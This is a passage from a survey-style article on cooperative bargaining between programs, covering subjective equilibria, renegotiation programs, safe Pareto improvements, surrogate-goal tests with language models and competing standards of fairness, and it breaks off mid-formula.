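Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit one of two programs. One is the fixed demand "always slot 2". The other is flexible and plays "slot 1 if the other program is 'always slot 1'; otherwise slot 2". Player 2 has good reason to consider the flexible program, since it gets 3 against any program that gives way and still gets 1 against "always slot 1".

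Let w be the probability that player 1 assigns to the flexible program. Player 1 can compare two replies:

- "Always slot 1" gets 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the fixed demand, so it averages 3w.
- "Always slot 2" gets 1 against both.

The fixed demand for slot 1 is better whenever w is more than 1/3. Player 1 cannot combine the advantages of both replies, because the flexible program yields only to the exact text "always slot 1", and adding a clause that sometimes gives way would change that text.

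Player 2 can reason the same way about player 1. If each thinks the other is as likely to be flexible as not, each submits a fixed demand and expects an average payoff of 1.5. One program then chooses slot 1 and the other slot 2, so both players get 0.

This is a *subjective equilibrium*. Player i's belief βᵢ assigns a probability to each program the other player might submit. Two programs and the players' beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player's program has the highest expected payoff under that player's belief. The beliefs may be wrong, as both are here. The two fixed demands are not a program equilibrium, because player 1 could get 1 instead of 0 by switching to slot 2.

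It is also miscoordination, like the clash between the 7–3 and 3–7 programs, because each demand belongs to a different efficient equilibrium.

A coin program does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to submit the flexible program or a coin program that insists on slot 2 against programs it does not recognize. Player 1 then gets 1.5 on average by demanding slot 1, but only 1 by submitting the matching coin program, because the flexible program does not yield to it.

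DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement. A player with unusual enough beliefs can justify many programs, so the example proves that sensible choices can lead to 0 but not that they often will. The researchers use the concept because they want programs that players would choose under a wide range of beliefs, including programs that can repair a failed agreement.

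### Learning with readable parameters

So far the players have chosen their programs by reasoning about what the other will submit. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) instead studies players who learn by small adjustments. Each player i has a parameter θᵢ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the other player's parameter. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The *coupling* γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter, and at γ = 0 neither responds. Each player repeatedly moves their parameter in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

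In the researchers' version of Chicken, cooperating means swerving. Both drivers get 3 if both swerve, a driver who swerves alone gets 1 while the other gets 5, and both get 0 if neither swerves. Suppose each currently swerves half the time. Raising your own probability of swerving by one percentage point lowers your expected payoff by 0.005, but the same rise in the other driver's probability raises it by 0.035. Moving your parameter towards swerving therefore raises your expected payoff if the other driver's probability rises by more than 1/7 as much as yours.

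For any symmetric game with two actions, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection. If R + T − P − S is positive, the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

When both players start near even odds, learning initially moves towards cooperation if γ is above γ* and towards defection if it is below.

| Game | R | S | T | P | γ* |
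|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1/7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Harsher prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5/7 |

Todorov and colleagues tested the formula in all four games with 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5 and 20 random starts for each. The players switched to cooperation close to the predicted values.

The threshold of 0 depends on the payoffs they chose. With the payoffs used earlier, where a hare is worth 3 and half a stag is worth 4, the formula gives (3 + 3 − 4 − 0)/(4 + 3 − 3 − 0) = 1/2. The safer it is to hunt hare, the more strongly the players have to respond to each other before learning leads them to hunt stag.

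Learning to cooperate does not guarantee an equilibrium either. In the prisoner's dilemma with a coupling of 0.7, well above the threshold, a player could still gain about 1 by moving away from the most cooperative setting. With a coupling of 1.5, neither player could gain this way. In another experiment, small neural networks learned the coupling along with the players' parameters. Networks that started above the threshold reached high total payoffs, but those that started with no coupling did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though they could represent cooperation.

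All four games reward both players when both cooperate, but in the battle of the sexes one player has to insist while the other gives way. Two players who start with the same parameter make the same adjustments, so at every stage both insist with the same probability p. The model has no shared coin, so they choose independently and each averages 3p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 4p(1 − p). However strong the coupling, this is at most 1, half of what a shared coin would give them.

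## Renegotiating after incompatible demands

Two players who submit "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" in the Scheduling Game both get 0, although meeting at slot 3 would have given each 1. Neither wants to drop their demand, because each expects the other to give in. But each could keep their demand and add a clause for what to do if the two demands clash.

A change of this kind can be a *safe Pareto improvement*, a concept from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022). In the paper, players delegate a game to representatives and cannot assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. The players jointly change the representatives' instructions, for example by ruling out some strategies, so that every player is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions.

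DiGiovanni and colleagues adapt the idea to program games. A transformation f turns each player's program pᵢ into a new program fᵢ(pᵢ). It is a safe Pareto improvement if no player gets less than with the original programs, whatever those are, and at least one player sometimes gets more. In their example, two parties who would go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won the war.

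A compromise, by contrast, replaces the players' demands. In the Scheduling Game, the players could toss a coin between slots 1 and 2 and average 2 each. But suppose each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will give way. Each then expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from insisting on their own slot, so both refuse the coin. If they keep their demands and agree to meet at slot 3 in case of a clash, each expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, so both accept without having to settle whose expectation is wrong.

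### Adding a renegotiation clause

DiGiovanni and colleagues put the clause into a *renegotiation program*. It contains a default program, which the player would have submitted anyway, and a renegotiation function, which replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. The program runs in four steps:

1. It checks whether the other program is a renegotiation program too. If not, it runs its default program against the other program.
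2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions return the same outcome, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it plays its default action.

Suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both functions turn any missed meeting into a meeting at slot 3. The players would miss each other under the defaults, so both programs choose slot 3 and each player gets 1. If player 2's default had been "always slot 1", the players would have met at slot 1, the functions would not have changed that outcome, and player 1 would have received 3.

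A player seems to lose nothing by adding the clause. If the other program does not renegotiate, or if the two functions return different outcomes, the default programs determine the outcome as before. If the functions agree, the player gets at least as much as before.

This reasoning fails if the other program reacts to the clause itself. The flexible program gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1", so if player 1 added a clause, the program would go to slot 2 and player 1 would get 0 instead of 3.

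DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. If two programs do not renegotiate, each must respond to the other as it would to the other's default. They find it implausible that a player would punish a program that treats that player no differently than its default would. The flexible program would meet the assumption if it yielded to "always slot 1" whether or not that program had a renegotiation clause. The researchers also assume that otherwise indifferent players choose to renegotiate, since the argument proves only that the clause does no harm.

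### Disagreeing about the improvement

In the example, both functions happened to return slot 3. With shared lotteries, the players can reach any payoffs in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and every point except (0, 0) is better for both than missing each other. Player 1 would most like a clash to end at slot 1, and player 2 at slot 2. If each writes a clause for their favourite slot, the functions return different outcomes and both players get 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

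DiGiovanni and colleagues propose *conditional set-valued renegotiation*, in which each program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a *selection function* shared by both programs picks an outcome efficient within the overlap. If they do not overlap, the default outcome stands.

Proposing a set of acceptable outcomes lets a player hold out for a good deal and still get something if the other player refuses it. Suppose player 1 accepts any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1. If player 2 accepts everything, the outcome in the overlap that is best for both players is (3, 1), so the selection function has to choose it. If player 2 accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1, the best outcome in the overlap is (1, 1). Player 1 would have earned nothing in that case by proposing only slot 1.

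Accepting more outcomes can also backfire. Suppose player 1 currently accepts only (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.8), and considers adding (1, 1):

| Outcomes player 2 accepts | Player 1 does not add (1, 1) | Player 1 adds (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| (2, 0.8) and (1, 1) | 2, 0.8 | 2, 0.8 or 1, 1 |

In the bottom row, neither (2, 0.8) nor (1, 1) is better for both players, so the selection function could pick either, and player 1 might get 1 instead of 2. Player 1 can avoid this by adding (1, 1) only against a program like the one in the top row. Each program's set therefore has to depend on how the other program chooses its set.

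DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to quarrel over which selection function to use. If two programs reach an outcome with one function, they can reach it with any other by both naming only that outcome. The players still have to use the same function, but this is a pure coordination problem, like agreeing on a programming language.

### The guaranteed minimum

The *Pareto meet minimum* gives each player the worst payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meetings at slot 1 or slot 2 and lotteries between the two, so their payoffs lie on the line from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Each player's lowest payoff on this line is 1, which player 1 gets at slot 2 and player 2 gets at slot 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as slot 3.

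Suppose the programs would otherwise end at (0, 0). Player 1 adds to its acceptable set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1, which is the line from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Player 2 adds the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The lines meet at (1, 1), so the sets now overlap even if they didn't before.

In general, let mᵢ be player i's payoff in the Pareto meet minimum and uᵢ the payoff that player i would otherwise get. Player i adds the outcomes that give the other player j exactly max(mⱼ, uⱼ) and player i at least max(mᵢ, uᵢ). In the example, no outcome that player 1 adds gives player 2 more than player 2 would get by giving in and meeting at slot 1.

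DiGiovanni and colleagues' main theorem has four conditions:

- Nobody punishes this kind of renegotiation. A program that never uses it responds to one that does as it would to that program's default.
- Nobody punishes a wider set. If player 1 adds these outcomes, player 2's program may accept some of them too, but otherwise leaves its own set unchanged.
- The selection function is *transitive*. If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one the function would have picked, the new pick must also be at least as good for both. Picking the highest total payoff, with a fixed rule for ties, satisfies this.
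- The players can vary the outcome continuously, for example with shared lotteries.

Suppose someone gets less than the Pareto meet minimum in a subjective equilibrium. According to the theorem, if every player adds these outcomes, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and everyone gets at least that minimum.

As with the simpler clause, widening the set cannot hurt player 1. If player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some, the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both players, so by transitivity player 1 does no worse. The same holds for player 2. The researchers again assume that indifferent players widen the set.

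*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three researchers work, describes the guarantee as a payoff no lower than that of each player's least preferred trade. The benefit depends on the game. If two players are dividing 10 units and each gets 0 when they fail to agree, the guarantee adds nothing, because each player's worst efficient outcome is also 0. If each player instead lost 5 when they failed to agree, the guarantee would raise their payoffs from −5 to 0, protecting them from the damage of a conflict without promising them a share of the gains.

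DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee cannot be any higher in games where at most one player can get their best payoff, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly and improve on the result every time. Suppose the Scheduling Game has ten rounds of renegotiation, and player 1 believes that player 2 will eventually accept outcomes that give player 1 as much as 2.9. Player 1 then sees no need to let player 2 have more than 1.1, and raises the limit on player 2's payoff from 1 by only 0.01 per round. If player 2 thinks and acts the same way, both end up with 1.1, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each. With other beliefs, the gain over (1, 1) can be as small as you like.

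### Why a player might punish renegotiation

DiGiovanni has since questioned several of the theorem's assumptions. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for 2026, raises the possibility that players might rely on crude signals, such as whether the other player uses safe Pareto improvements at all, because responding to finer details would leave them open to exploitation. A player who refuses to renegotiate could then demand more from anyone willing to renegotiate.

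The assumption about wider sets has a similar weakness. The published program offers its fallback to any program that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively that program bargains. The other player therefore has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni suggests offering the fallback only to players who do not bargain harder in response, but has yet to formally confirm that this works.

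The theorem also requires each program to verify how the other would have responded to different programs. Without this, a player cannot tell whether the other is exploiting their willingness to renegotiate. Finally, the players must submit their programs simultaneously. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this condition, but this needs checking because a player who commits first may influence what the other does.

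Making conflict less harmful can also change players' initial demands. Suppose player 2 demands slot 2, and player 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that player 2 will give way. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 1 gives player 1 an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so player 1 gives way and gets 1, while player 2 gets 3. If a clash would end at slot 3, insisting gives player 1 an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so player 1 insists. The players then end up at slot 3, where player 2 gets 1 instead of 3. The renegotiation clause is safe for any given pair of default programs, but here it changed player 1's default.

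A player may therefore refuse to renegotiate unless the other's demands meet some condition. DiGiovanni considers two:

- *Participation independence* requires a player to make the same demand as if the other player had not taken part in the improvement.
- *Foreknowledge independence* requires a player to make the same demand as if they had known in advance that the other would not take part.

Player 1 meets participation independence because the players submit their programs simultaneously, so player 2's actual choice cannot affect player 1's demand. But player 1 violates foreknowledge independence, because they would have conceded if they had known that player 2 would not renegotiate. DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

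### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Players who cannot read each other's code can still make promises that others can check by watching the game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) calls these *ex post verifiable* commitments. Courts or the fear of losing their reputation could make players keep them.

In their main example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Before acting, they can play a *token game*. Each writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have promised to convert each result into a lottery over real actions, with these average payoffs:

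| Country 1, country 2 | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Announce, announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announce, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, but its own formula gives −4.)

The extra payoffs come from actions that the countries would normally avoid. If only one country claims the whole seaway, it provokes international outrage and gets −10. If both claim all of it, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, a higher total than any outcome in the original column. A lottery that gives the 8 to country 1 two-thirds of the time and to country 2 otherwise has expected payoffs of (5, 2).

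Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players ignore actions that are always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if only the scale of the payoffs differs. Each country then writes down whatever it would have done anyway, and neither can end up worse off. A country that sent its navy more readily because it now loses 4 from war instead of 10 would break the second assumption.

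The researchers also study *disarmament*, in which players promise not to take certain actions, and *default-conditional* commitments, in which players credibly reveal what they would have done and promise to act on that basis. The type of commitment affects how hard it is to find a safe Pareto improvement. In the table, "polynomial time" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. Nobody knows a method this fast for NP-complete or NP-hard problems.

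| Commitment | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Decide whether an improvement exists | NP-complete |
| Disarmament | Check whether a given promise is an improvement | As hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure |
| Token game with lotteries | Decide whether an improvement exists | Polynomial time |
| Token game with a single real outcome for each result | Decide whether an improvement exists | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players; NP-complete if the game is in a compact format |
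| One player acts on their own revealed default | Find an improvement | NP-hard |
| All players act on everyone's revealed defaults | Decide whether an improvement exists | One exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after removing dominated actions |

Oesterheld and Conitzer had already found that the search is NP-complete for players who instruct representatives, under specific assumptions about how the representatives play.

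### Adding payments and bets

Token games can achieve more if the players can also pay each other. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of a lopsided game of Chicken. The drivers get (6, 1) if only driver 1 goes straight, (1, 5) if only driver 2 does, (3, 3) if both swerve and (−9, −9) if they crash. If the token result is that only driver 2 goes straight, the players instead carry out (6, 1), which has a higher total payoff, and driver 1 pays 4 to driver 2. The payoffs are then (2, 5), so driver 1 gains 1 and driver 2 loses nothing. Similar promises for the other results raise driver 1's payoff or leave it unchanged, and never change driver 2's.

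If a driver who dares alone gets 5 and the other gets 1, every outcome except a crash totals 6, and payments between the drivers can no longer improve the result. The drivers can still sell a bet to an outsider, under which, if both write "dare", they avoid the crash, take an outcome totalling 6 and pay the outsider 24. Each driver then ends up with −9, as in a crash, so their incentives do not change. If each dares one time in six, the bet pays out once in 36 games and is worth 24/36 = 2/3 on average. At that price, each driver gains 1/3 whatever happens. The sale must not affect how they play, so the researchers keep the price hidden until afterwards and rule out other commitments before the sale.

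Players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff. This sometimes makes an improvement possible where an ordinary token game allows none, but in a two-player game, only one player can benefit from that improvement.

The researchers compared these methods on 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments or with destroyed payoffs produced improvements more often than the earlier methods, and payments helped most. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. The payoffs were independent random numbers, so the results may not carry over to real negotiations, where conflicts have more structure.

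### Tests with language models

A *surrogate goal* is a safe Pareto improvement for threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the ads. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob suffers no harm if she carries out the threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016.

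Alice has to believe that the agent has this goal. One question in DiGiovanni's agenda is whether she could check the goal directly, which might be easier than checking how a program would have responded to every alternative.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount. They compared four methods:

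- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer both threats alike. The researchers used GPT-3.5 for this.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat and then respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model could not see the original threat when it responded.
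- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt. The researchers also tested whether the models began to give weight to money being burned when nobody was making a threat, and whether their general abilities suffered. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, while the prompt and fine-tuning had strong ones on some models and tests.

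These experiments measured whether a model can carry out a safe Pareto improvement when set up to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk also wants to know whether models would block one by mistake. DiGiovanni's agenda proposes tests for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, fail to suggest an improvement when one is clearly advisable, or misjudge the other party's incentives. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives criteria for what counts as a clear failure and a workflow for building these tests.

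So far the agenda offers only an anecdotal judgement that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. It doesn't name the models or give scores. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

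## Bargaining when the parties disagree about what is fair

Two parties can make incompatible demands without being greedy, because each may sincerely consider a different division fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that they can use a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing about fairness. But that only makes the clash less harmful, and a party that wants a share of the gains still needs a policy for offers it considers unfair. If its program accepts them, rivals who read the code will offer nothing better, but if it refuses them all, it gets nothing from anyone whose standard differs even slightly from its own.

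In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes accepting a bargain you consider unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the bargain you consider fair.

His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other. In each round, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. If both defect throughout, each gets 8. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 12, which you consider fair. Suppose a rival will cooperate in only three rounds and expects you to cooperate in all four, which would give you 9 and the rival 14. Accepting would earn you 1 more than mutual defection, but every rival who read your code would then offer you the same deal, so you should refuse.

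Suppose the rival sincerely believes that (12, 12) favours you and that (11, 13) is fair. (In this game the rival can get at most 12⅔ if you get 11, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.) If you agree to (11, 13), you give others a reason to adopt similar standards. Yudkowsky suggests that you could settle on (10, 11) instead. The rival then gets 11, less than the 12 it would get under your standard, so it gains nothing by disagreeing. The rival can accept for the same reason, since you get 10, less than the 11 you would get under its standard, and both of you still get more than 8.

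To find such a deal, each side can prepare a list that starts with the outcome it considers fair and gets worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). If the two standards of fairness are not too far apart, the lists should reach a common outcome. Otherwise the parties fall back on mutual defection.

The comparison has to include everything the other side can gain elsewhere. Suppose you sell a buyer only half the usual quantity because the price is unfairly low. If the buyer can get the same deal from another seller, it ends up with the full quantity at the low price, so your smaller sale has not penalised it.

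### Refusing some of the time

A program that can only accept or reject a demand can still apply Yudkowsky's principle by accepting unfair demands with a probability low enough to make them unprofitable.

Suppose two players are dividing 10 units and get nothing if they disagree, and the responder considers 5 each fair. If the responder accepts a demand for 6 with probability just under 5/6, the demander expects just under 6 × 5/6 = 5 and would do slightly better by asking for 5. The responder expects about 4 × 5/6, or 3.3. The table gives the limit on the acceptance probability for larger demands.

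| Demand | Accept with probability just under | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.56 |

If disagreement pays the demander b instead of 0, the limit on the probability of acceptance is (f − b)/(d − b), where d is the demand and f is what the responder considers fair for the demander. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applies this to the four-round game. You accept (11, 13) with probability (12 − 8)/(13 − 8) = 80%. The rival then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, and you average 10.4.

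The demander must not be able to predict the draw. A program that could read the random number in advance would demand 6 whenever that demand would be accepted, and 5 otherwise.

### Giving each side what the other allows

Random refusal wastes a lot. In the first row of the table, the players lose all 10 units one time in six. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested that each side should receive what the other considers fair for it. In the four-round game, you get 11, which the rival considers fair for you, and the rival gets 12, which you consider fair for it. Both of you do better than at (10, 11).

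If you and a rival are dividing 10, and you think 5 each is fair but the rival thinks it deserves 6, each side can take only what the other thinks it deserves. You then get 4 and the rival gets 5. This wastes one unit, but you do better than the 3.33 you would average by refusing at random. Two programs could do this by reading each other's standards of fairness and demanding only what the other's standard allows. They would need another rule for cases where each side thinks the other deserves more than the other claims, because the two demands would then add up to more than 10.

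Each side's standard determines only what the other side gets, so a side can't raise its own payoff by changing its standard, but it also loses nothing by setting an unfair one. One commenter worried about "pirates", his term for rivals who choose whatever is worst for you when their own payoff is the same either way. A pirate could declare that you deserve only 1, and you would get 1 while the pirate still got 5.

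A small penalty removes the indifference. Suppose that for every unit you fall short of your fair share, you require the rival to fall short of its fair share by k units. In Yudkowsky's list, k is 1/2. If the rival uses the same rate and thinks it deserves 6, the best deal that satisfies both sides gives you x and the rival y, where

5 − y = k(5 − x) and 4 − x = k(6 − y).

The solution is x = 4 − k/(1 − k) and y = 5 − k/(1 − k). Each side therefore gets k/(1 − k) less than under Armstrong's rule.

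| Penalty rate k | You get | Rival gets | Rival's loss from claiming 6 instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 0.11 |
| 1/100 | 3.99 | 4.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 (Armstrong) | 4 | 5 | 0 |

At a rate of 1/100, the pirate who declares that you deserve only 1 loses about 0.04, which is enough to deter anyone who cares only about their own payoff. Deterring a rival who takes some pleasure in your loss requires a larger penalty. The commenter expected the penalty to shrink towards zero between very capable programs that can read each other perfectly.

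Yudkowsky argued that if some players in a population give in to unfair demands, a negligible penalty from everyone else will not stop people from making them. Suppose one player in ten accepts 4. A rival who claims 6 instead of 5 gains 1 against such a player and loses k/(1 − k) against anyone else. The claim is unprofitable on average only if 0.9 × k/(1 − k) is more than 0.1, which means k must be above 1/10. In general, the penalty rate has to exceed the proportion of players who give in.

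### Three or more players

*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (Garrabrant, 2017) extends the idea to any number of players. Each player i has a *fair set* Fᵢ of the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that belongs to every fair set and is Pareto optimal among such outcomes.

The sets might not overlap, so Garrabrant restricts them. Player i must have at least one response it considers fair, whatever strategies the others use. If two responses are fair, any lottery between them must be fair too, and the fair responses must not change abruptly as the others' strategies change. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, guarantees that all the fair sets share a suitable outcome.

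One of the two-player examples shows how much players can lose by disagreeing about what is fair. In a prisoner's dilemma, player 1 cooperates with probability p and gets 2q − p, while player 2 cooperates with probability q and gets 2p − q. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, so that it gets 1.1 and the other gets 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it also requires the other's payoff to drop below 0.8, by 0.1 for every unit of its own shortfall. The best outcome that both consider fair is for each to cooperate with probability 23/30. Both then get about 0.77, although they would have got 1 each by always cooperating.

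The theorem guarantees an agreement, but not a good one. Suppose three players each choose a probability of contributing to a common project. Players 1 and 2 each feel exploited if at least one other player is less likely to contribute than they are. Player 3 feels exploited if its probability is more than half the lower of the other two. These standards satisfy Garrabrant's conditions. But player 1 will contribute no more than player 3, who will contribute no more than half as much as player 1, so the only outcome all three consider fair is that nobody contributes. Player 3's demanding standard prevents even players 1 and 2 from cooperating with each other.

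A third player who cannot act can also cause problems. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, a sequel, adds an onlooker to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players consider equal cooperation fair. The onlooker's payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Any change that helps the players hurts the onlooker, so every outcome counts as efficient and the procedure can select mutual defection. The sequel generalises the method to handle players who have preferences but no control.

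Adding players could in principle recover what Armstrong's rule wastes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed giving it to a third party, Charlie. If Alice thinks 5 each is fair and Bob thinks he deserves 6, Alice gets 4, Bob gets 5 and Charlie gets the remaining 1. But if Bob actually thinks 5 is fair, Charlie could secretly pay him 0.5 to claim 6, and both would gain 0.5 at Alice's expense. The commenter suggested giving Charlie slightly less or involving more people to make bribery harder, but conceded that the idea fails if everyone has to make one deal together.

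### Competing standards of fairness

So far each player has already had a standard of fairness. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asks only how to apply it. A real definition is hard to find, partly because the players' payoffs have no common scale. Doubling all of one player's payoffs leaves that player's choices unchanged, so the equality in (12, 12) may mean nothing.

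*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affects familiar standards. In an asymmetric battle of the sexes, two people can meet at a Bach concert, with payoffs (4, 1), or at a Stravinsky concert, with payoffs (2, 2). The table compares three standards in this game and in a version with player 2's payoffs multiplied by 4.

| Standard | Original payoffs | Player 2's payoffs × 4 |
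|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: highest total | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 8) |
| Egalitarian: highest payoff for the worse-off player | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Bach (4, 4) |
| Nash: highest product of gains over disagreement | Fair coin toss (3, 1.5) | Fair coin toss (3, 6) |

Changing the units reverses the first two recommendations but doesn't affect Nash's. Stastny and colleagues list another standard with this property, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although a commenter on Yudkowsky's post concluded that Nash's product is the only reasonable one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most that each could gain. Making some outcomes more valuable can leave a player worse off under Nash's standard, while adding an option can change how the existing ones rank under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* uses no payoff numbers.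 A mediator learns only which direction of change each party would most prefer, so stretching a party's payoff scale unevenly makes no difference as long as the order of its preferences stays the same.

Some demands fail every impartial standard, meaning every standard that ignores which player is which. Suppose one equilibrium gives payoffs of (15, 10) and another gives (1, 11). An impartial standard treats (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10), so it cannot rank (1, 11) above (15, 10). In symmetric games, all impartial standards select a fair coin toss if the players can use one. They can disagree in asymmetric games such as the choice of concert, where each standard has a respectable argument behind it.

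If player 1 is a utilitarian and player 2 an egalitarian, they insist on different concerts and both get 0. Armstrong's rule would give each player the payoff that the other allows, which is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. They can reach (2, 1) with a lottery that picks Bach, Stravinsky or different concerts with probability 1/3 each. This outcome is also the Pareto meet minimum of the game, because the efficient outcome that each player considers fair is its own favourite and the other player's least favourite.

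Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with agents that learned to cooperate by trial and error in four repeated games. They paired agents from separate training runs, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems independently. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually still cooperated. In the other two, which were lopsided bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same standard of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones. In one of these games, some agents mistook an opponent's different standard for cheating and punished it.

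The researchers then gave each agent a set of standards it would accept. If an agent noticed that its opponent was following another standard, it picked again at random from its own set and punished only real defection. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had nothing in common. But flexible agents could be exploited. An agent that accepted both a utilitarian standard and one that penalised inequality always ended up following the second against an opponent that accepted only that one.

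Human bargainers may not have a fixed standard of fairness to program. Zwick and Mak argue that the same person can be selfish in one context and averse to inequality in another, and that people want less fairness as its price rises.

### A standard that does not reward threats

Standards also differ in whether they reward threats. Under Nash's threat formula, a player gets a better deal by finding a way to hurt the other player while doing little harm to itself. In 2022 Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer, proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value as a standard that is harder to influence with threats. Garrabrant told a reader that he did not intend to return to the work on fair sets and named Diffractor as the person working on the subject.

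Suppose Bob can help Alice, rest or vandalise her property, and Alice can only offer him money.

| Bob's action | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rest | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Vandalise | −6 | 2 | −4 |

Under Nash's formula, Bob threatens vandalism, so Alice gets (10 − 6 − 2)/2 = 1 and Bob gets 9. Without the option of vandalism, Alice would get 5.5 and Bob 4.5. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob 3 to help, which is the most he could get by acting on his own, and keeps 7, whether or not he can vandalise anything.

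When both players have several actions, a coin toss decides who has the initiative. If player 1 has it, player 1 picks a strategy and pays player 2 just enough to choose the reply with the highest total payoff instead of the reply player 2 would prefer. The most that player 1 can earn this way is

S₁ = max over a of [max over b of (u₁ + u₂) − max over b of u₂],

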